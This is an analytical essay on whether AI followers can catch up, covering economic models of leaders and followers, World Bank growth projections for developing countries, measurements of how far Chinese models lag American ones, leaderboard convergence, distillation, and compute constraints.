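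The same acceleration helps the follower if the leader stops. During a pause that both sides respect, the capability gap stays fixed, but both sides' compute keeps growing. A follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two years.

Overtaking depends on the follower's own research, because the follower has nothing left to borrow once it draws level with the leader. At equal capability, Gan's follower does research at 13 percent of the leader's full speed. The leader can therefore stay ahead by putting 0.86 percent of its compute into research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. The share is so small partly because Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research. A leader can try to delay catch-up by restricting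 the follower's own research or the diffusion that lets it borrow. Halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Gan does not estimate how hard either would be.

The model assumes a constant diffusion rate, but a real follower with more compute could probably make better use of what it learns, as Nelson and Phelps's concept of absorptive capacity would suggest. The model also assumes that borrowing is a steady flow, whereas a follower that stole the leader's trained model would close the capability gap in one step.

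### Projections for developing economies

For most countries, the more important question is whether using AI will help their whole economies catch up. The World Bank argues that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. This claim is about spreading expertise. Training enough doctors, teachers and agricultural advisers can take generations, and AI tools could supply some of their knowledge much sooner. In Gerschenkron's terms, software would substitute for scarce skilled people.

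It is not a forecast of income. At 2 percent growth a year, income rises about sevenfold in a century, and an economy would have to grow by about 22 percent a year to do the same in a decade. The World Bank's own projections are far lower. In its most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth from 4.1 to 4.9 percent a year in developing countries and from 1.2 to 3.6 percent in advanced ones. The advanced economies gain three times as much, so the developing countries' lead in growth shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. AI could thus make poor countries richer while slowing their convergence with rich ones. If these growth rates lasted, developing countries' output relative to that of advanced economies would take about 55 years to double with AI, against about 25 without it.

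The World Bank attributes the difference mainly to advanced economies having more jobs in which AI is useful and adopting it more widely, which accounts for about two-thirds of the gap in expected productivity gains. In April 2025, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8 percent in upper-middle-income countries and 0.7 percent in low-income ones. Developing countries also risk losing a smaller share of their jobs. Generative AI could automate about 4.5 percent of them, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries.

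The evidence that AI can spread expertise comes from trials and a survey of about 4,200 firms in six developing countries and the United States. In Ghana, pupils who used a mathematics tutor called Rori by text message for an hour a week gained nearly a year of learning in eight months, at a cost of about five dollars each. But an AI business adviser on WhatsApp in Kenya helped only the small businesses that were already doing well, as one would expect if absorptive capacity matters. The World Bank also reports that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The individual successes are encouraging but are weak evidence about what happens when a whole country adopts such tools.

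In *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), the World Bank says AI can offer this lifeline only if governments quickly improve power, connectivity, skills and institutions. These conditions are demanding. In Sub-Saharan Africa, about a third of rural schools lack regular electricity, and 89 percent of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text.

Daniel Björkegren, an economist who works on the same question with David Lagakos and Mitchell VanVuren in *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* (2026), suspects that many poorer countries are preparing for the wrong kind of AI. His essay *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* distinguishes AI that makes information abundant from AI that makes intelligence abundant. Language models of around 2024 were good at retrieving existing knowledge, and many poorer countries plan to deliver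 that knowledge cheaply through small models on mobile phones. Rich countries are preparing for AI that does knowledge work itself. Björkegren leaves open whether such AI would leave poorer countries behind or let them skip the stage of training large numbers of knowledge workers. His distinction is a problem for the World Bank's advice to concentrate on small, cheap tools, because a farmer may get excellent advice by text message while companies abroad automate entire research departments.

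The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving offers a simple model of how this could widen the gap between countries, in which poorer countries adopt AI a fixed number of years after the leader. When the leader grows faster, the same lag becomes a larger gap in income. With a lag of 20 years, a follower has 67 percent of the leader's income if the leader grows by 2 percent a year, but only 14 percent if the leader grows by 10 percent.

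The assumption of a fixed lag is probably too pessimistic. According to the World Bank, steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, while middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. Visiting a chatbot, however, is a much smaller step than reorganizing an economy around AI. The lag also shrinks in the Nelson-Phelps equation when the leader speeds up, because there is more to borrow. With c at 5 percent and the leader growing by 10 percent, the follower would be 11 years behind instead of 20, but would still have only a third of the leader's income. To keep its income at 67 percent of the leader's, it would have to cut its lag to four years.

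Trade could spread some of the gains to countries that adopt AI slowly. *AI meets trade* (2026), a working paper from Harvard's Growth Lab, models trade among many countries and industries. In its central scenario, AI raises growth in real income per head by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year, depending on the country, which adds 1 to 10 percent to income after a decade. Countries that lag in adoption still benefit from cheaper imports made with AI, but they have to adopt it themselves to stay competitive in the industries it affects most.

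## How far behind AI followers are and how much they borrow

Gan's six-month lag came from a scenario, but several groups have tried to measure the real one. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. By this method, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In November 2025, for example, the best Chinese models scored about 145, which OpenAI's o3 had passed in April, so the calendar lag was seven months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 that November, so the capability gap was about 9 points.

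Chinese models came closer to the American frontier in 2026. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated Kimi K3's score on Epoch AI's index at 155.5, which would put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the frontier. On another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, it was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.

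The two indexes disagree partly because they use different tests. Kimi K3 is good at short coding problems and at agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Together, these make up 58 percent of Artificial Analysis's index. Epoch AI's index includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which Kimi K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

Epoch AI also adjusts for difficulty. Its method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope s:

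score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

With a made-up slope of 0.1, two models with capabilities of 160 and 155 score 95.3 and 92.4 percent on an easy benchmark (D = 130), so the follower's score is 3 percent lower. On a hard benchmark (D = 157.5), they score 56 and 44 percent, so the follower's score is 22 percent lower, although neither model has changed.

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the news company, found that Chinese models performed 9 percent below American ones in May 2026 and 6 percent below in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent below over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was around 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. Converting a percentage into months requires knowing how fast the leader's score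 is rising. A follower that is 3 percent behind is one month late if the leader's score rises by 3 percent a month, but six months late if it rises by half a percent a month. Scores rise slowly on tests that both sides have nearly mastered, so a small percentage gap can mean a long lag.

Two estimates of the lag in months could both be right even if they differ, because some are warnings about the future. A Mozilla report puts Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In the same outlet's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November that the lag may reach nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

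### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public rankings leave out models that developers keep to themselves. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, and Anthropic announced it on April 7. Fable 5, which scores about the same, came out in June. The American frontier may have been three and a half months ahead of public models, although the February version of Mythos Preview may have been weaker than the one announced in April.

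If the leader has a better model it hasn't released, the capability gap is wider but the lag in time is the same, because the lag depends on when the leader passed the follower's present level. Kimi K3's lag of four to five months would be longer only if American developers had also finished the models it now matches well before releasing them. scaling01 thinks American developers hold models back for longer, both to test their safety and because the law on releasing models with dangerous capabilities is uncertain.

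scaling01 also asked when a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview. Extending the Chinese trend gives March 2027, 11 months after the model's announcement, with a 90 percent band from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. The individual trends of Moonshot and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) reach that level in late December 2026. These dates are shaky, since they extrapolate from a few releases and scaling01 had to convert Mythos Preview's score from Anthropic's own version of the index. Still, a follower that is five months behind by one definition can easily be eight to 11 months behind by another.

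### Catching up without copying

Followers have narrowed the gap on some measures, but that alone does not show they did it by borrowing. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studied LM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's rating lead over the tenth-ranked model fell by 53 percent, and its lead over the fiftieth fell by 66 percent.

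Raman and colleagues looked at 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its best model, and measured the improvement in eight categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. A developer that was 10 points further behind its best rival gained 4.8 points more in that category with its next model. Chance errors in the old models' ratings could produce the same pattern, as De Long found with Baumol's data, but correcting for them barely changed the estimate.

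If followers caught up by copying, a stronger rival should give them more to copy and lead to a stronger next model. To test this, Raman and colleagues split the gap into its two parts:

new rating = constants + 0.363 × old rating − 0.078 × best rival's rating

The estimated effect of the best rival's strength on a new model's rating is slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The standard error is 0.116, so a rival 10 points stronger could be associated with anything from a 3-point fall to a 1.5-point rise in the new model's rating. This is evidence against a large benefit from strong rivals, but the test could easily miss some kinds of borrowing. Most developers face nearly the same best rival in any quarter, and the regression removes changes that all developers share in that quarter, which would include the benefit of a published breakthrough.

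Raman and colleagues suggest that diminishing returns might explain the catch-up they found. Suppose that every doubling of total effort on mathematics adds 20 rating points. A developer that has put in 8 units of effort is 60 points ahead of one that has put in 1. If each now adds 3 units, the leader gains 9 points and the follower 40, and the gap falls to 29. The follower narrows the gap without copying anything, because early gains take less effort. Raman and colleagues cannot distinguish this effect from borrowing with their data.

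scaling01 gives several other possible reasons why Chinese scores on Artificial Analysis's index have risen faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. Distillation is one. It may also be easier to make progress once the leader has shown what is possible, and developers can train for the skills that well-known benchmarks test. The comparison also singles out Moonshot and Z.ai, the two Chinese developers that improved fastest, so part of the result may be luck.

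### Papers, people and distillation

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The homegrown part comes from China's own compute, talent and data. The derived part includes distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and returning researchers. They want American developers to be able to slow down safely, so they care most about what would happen to the gap if the leader slowed. In Gan's model, the answer depends heavily on how much the follower borrows.

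Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a channel helps a follower gain on the leader only if it helps the follower more. Published research often doesn't, because leaders read papers too, though it can spread fast. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. But a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved on. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so even with copying they have still had to find out what works. Nelson and Phelps would have recognized this work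 as what absorptive capacity requires.

Open weights also help both sides. American developers can use much of the original Chinese work because it is public, including DeepSeek's methods for reducing the memory a model needs (multi-head latent attention) and for training it by trial and error (GRPO). A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another congressional committee found that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. The leading country therefore borrows too, although this borrowing involves using models more than training frontier ones.

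Staff movement probably favours the leaders. Researchers leave large American developers for smaller ones, and some take know-how with them. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for prices, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay.

Distillation is the form of borrowing most likely to favour followers, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its own R1, one with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3 percent on a mathematics benchmark, against 97.3 percent for R1. On a harder set of science questions, it scored 62.1 percent against 71.5, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 33.8. Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it admits is patchy, that distillation can make a follower's compute go several times as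 far. If the factor were four, a tenfold disadvantage in compute would effectively shrink to two and a half times. But the leader can withhold its best models, and a follower still has to run its own large-scale trial-and-error training to get good reasoning.

There is plenty of evidence that Chinese developers distil American models. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the Washington think tank SCSP, reports that Anthropic alleges four Chinese companies were behind more than 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified the counts. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of Chinese developers' strategy and wrote that it makes development faster and cheaper. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026)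 relates that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patent applications and found that several military-linked institutions had trained models on American outputs. This evidence is firmer because it comes from the researchers' own publications, but it concerns defence applications, not the leading commercial models.

This evidence doesn't establish how much weaker Chinese models would be without distillation. Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, whose R1 model had brought China within roughly 3 points of the American frontier on Epoch AI's index in January 2025. The gap then grew to about 9 points by November, even though the security agencies say the campaigns had begun by late 2024. SCSP accepts that benchmarks cannot separate the effects of distillation from those of China's own engineering. The House committee's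 finding that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on extracted capabilities therefore goes further than the benchmark evidence supports. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the whole dispute as a sign of American unease about Chinese open models. That may be true of the politics, but it doesn't rebut the evidence that distillation is widespread.

Kimi K3 also ranked above Fable 5 in a popular web page design contest. Distillation can bring a follower close to its teacher, but the follower has to do some work of its own to pass the teacher, even in one narrow skill.

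### Followers with and without compute

American developers that fall behind are a useful comparison because they can buy chips that Chinese developers cannot. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for several 2025 models. The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

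| Model | Developer | Released in 2025 | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January | 4 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February | 350 | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July | 500 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July | 4.8 | 145.3 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August | 66 | 150.0 |

Elon Musk founded xAI only in 2023, so it is a true latecomer. Grok 4 scored slightly above o3, the best earlier OpenAI model on the index, so money and chips took xAI from nothing to the frontier in about two years. But Alibaba came within about 2 points of Grok 4 in the same month with roughly a hundredth of the compute, and OpenAI passed it a month later with perhaps an eighth. These figures leave out the compute used for experiments. They also leave out the compute behind any other model whose outputs were used in training, which makes models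 trained that way look more efficient than they were.

xAI did not stay in front either. In July 2026, scaling01's comparison of leading American developers covered only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. By November, Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counted three American frontier champions and dozens of strong Chinese developers.

Google recovered from further back. In July 2026 scaling01 found it behind Chinese developers on Artificial Analysis's index and said its trend "doesn't look good either". On October 28 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then open only to selected users, took first place on that index. It held the lead for less than two weeks, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. scaling01's trends had Chinese models reaching first place only in late 2027. Google's recovery is a reason to distrust such trends, and it suggests that a follower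 with ample compute can close a gap within months. But it is poor evidence for an advantage of backwardness, because Google helped invent the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, and had a leader's staff, data and chips all along.

The difference in compute also explains the lasting gap between the two countries better than any lack of Chinese ideas does. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, attributes the seven-month lag partly to this difference. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu AI as suggesting it may be widening. If AI speeds up AI research, the gap could also grow, as it does in Gan's model, because the side with more chips can run more AIs as researchers.

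### Chinese substitutes for scarce chips

China's response to the shortage of chips resembles what Gerschenkron called substitution, in that the state supplies capital where private investors might not. Its national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan, about 47 billion dollars, for a third phase in 2024, with the finance ministry and the large state-owned banks among the investors. Witte did much the same for Russian heavy industry. State funding works more slowly for chips than it did for heavy industry, because advanced chips are about as hard to copy as jet engines.

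Developers have learned to train models with less compute. Gerschenkron's late industrializers bought expensive machinery to save on scarce factory labour. Chinese AI developers also economize on what they lack, but they have good engineers and too few chips, so they save on capital instead. Bloomberg Intelligence describes the Chinese approach as leaner and more efficient, though perhaps with some loss of performance. Epoch AI says that a shortage of compute may push developers to try risky ideas that a company with a far larger training run would avoid.

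Open release may also be a substitute. A developer with few chips cannot serve many users, but if it publishes the weights, customers can run the model on their own chips. The House Homeland Security Committee sees open release as a deliberate national strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on Chinese models. The state surely encourages it, but companies have also changed course for their own reasons. Baidu, the Chinese search company, gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases.

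The parallels with Witte and with factory labour are interpretations. The House committee's own historical comparison is with Huawei and ZTE, Chinese makers of telephone equipment whose cheap products spread through American networks before Congress paid to remove them. Yu, Huang and Huang (2026) discuss latecomers directly and argue that AI is eroding the advantages that earlier ones relied on. This is easy to believe of a country that hoped to industrialize on cheap labour, if machines can do the same work for less, but harder to believe of AI developers. DeepSeek and Moonshot started late and came within months of the frontier, with help from published methods and, according to American agencies, from the leaders' own models.
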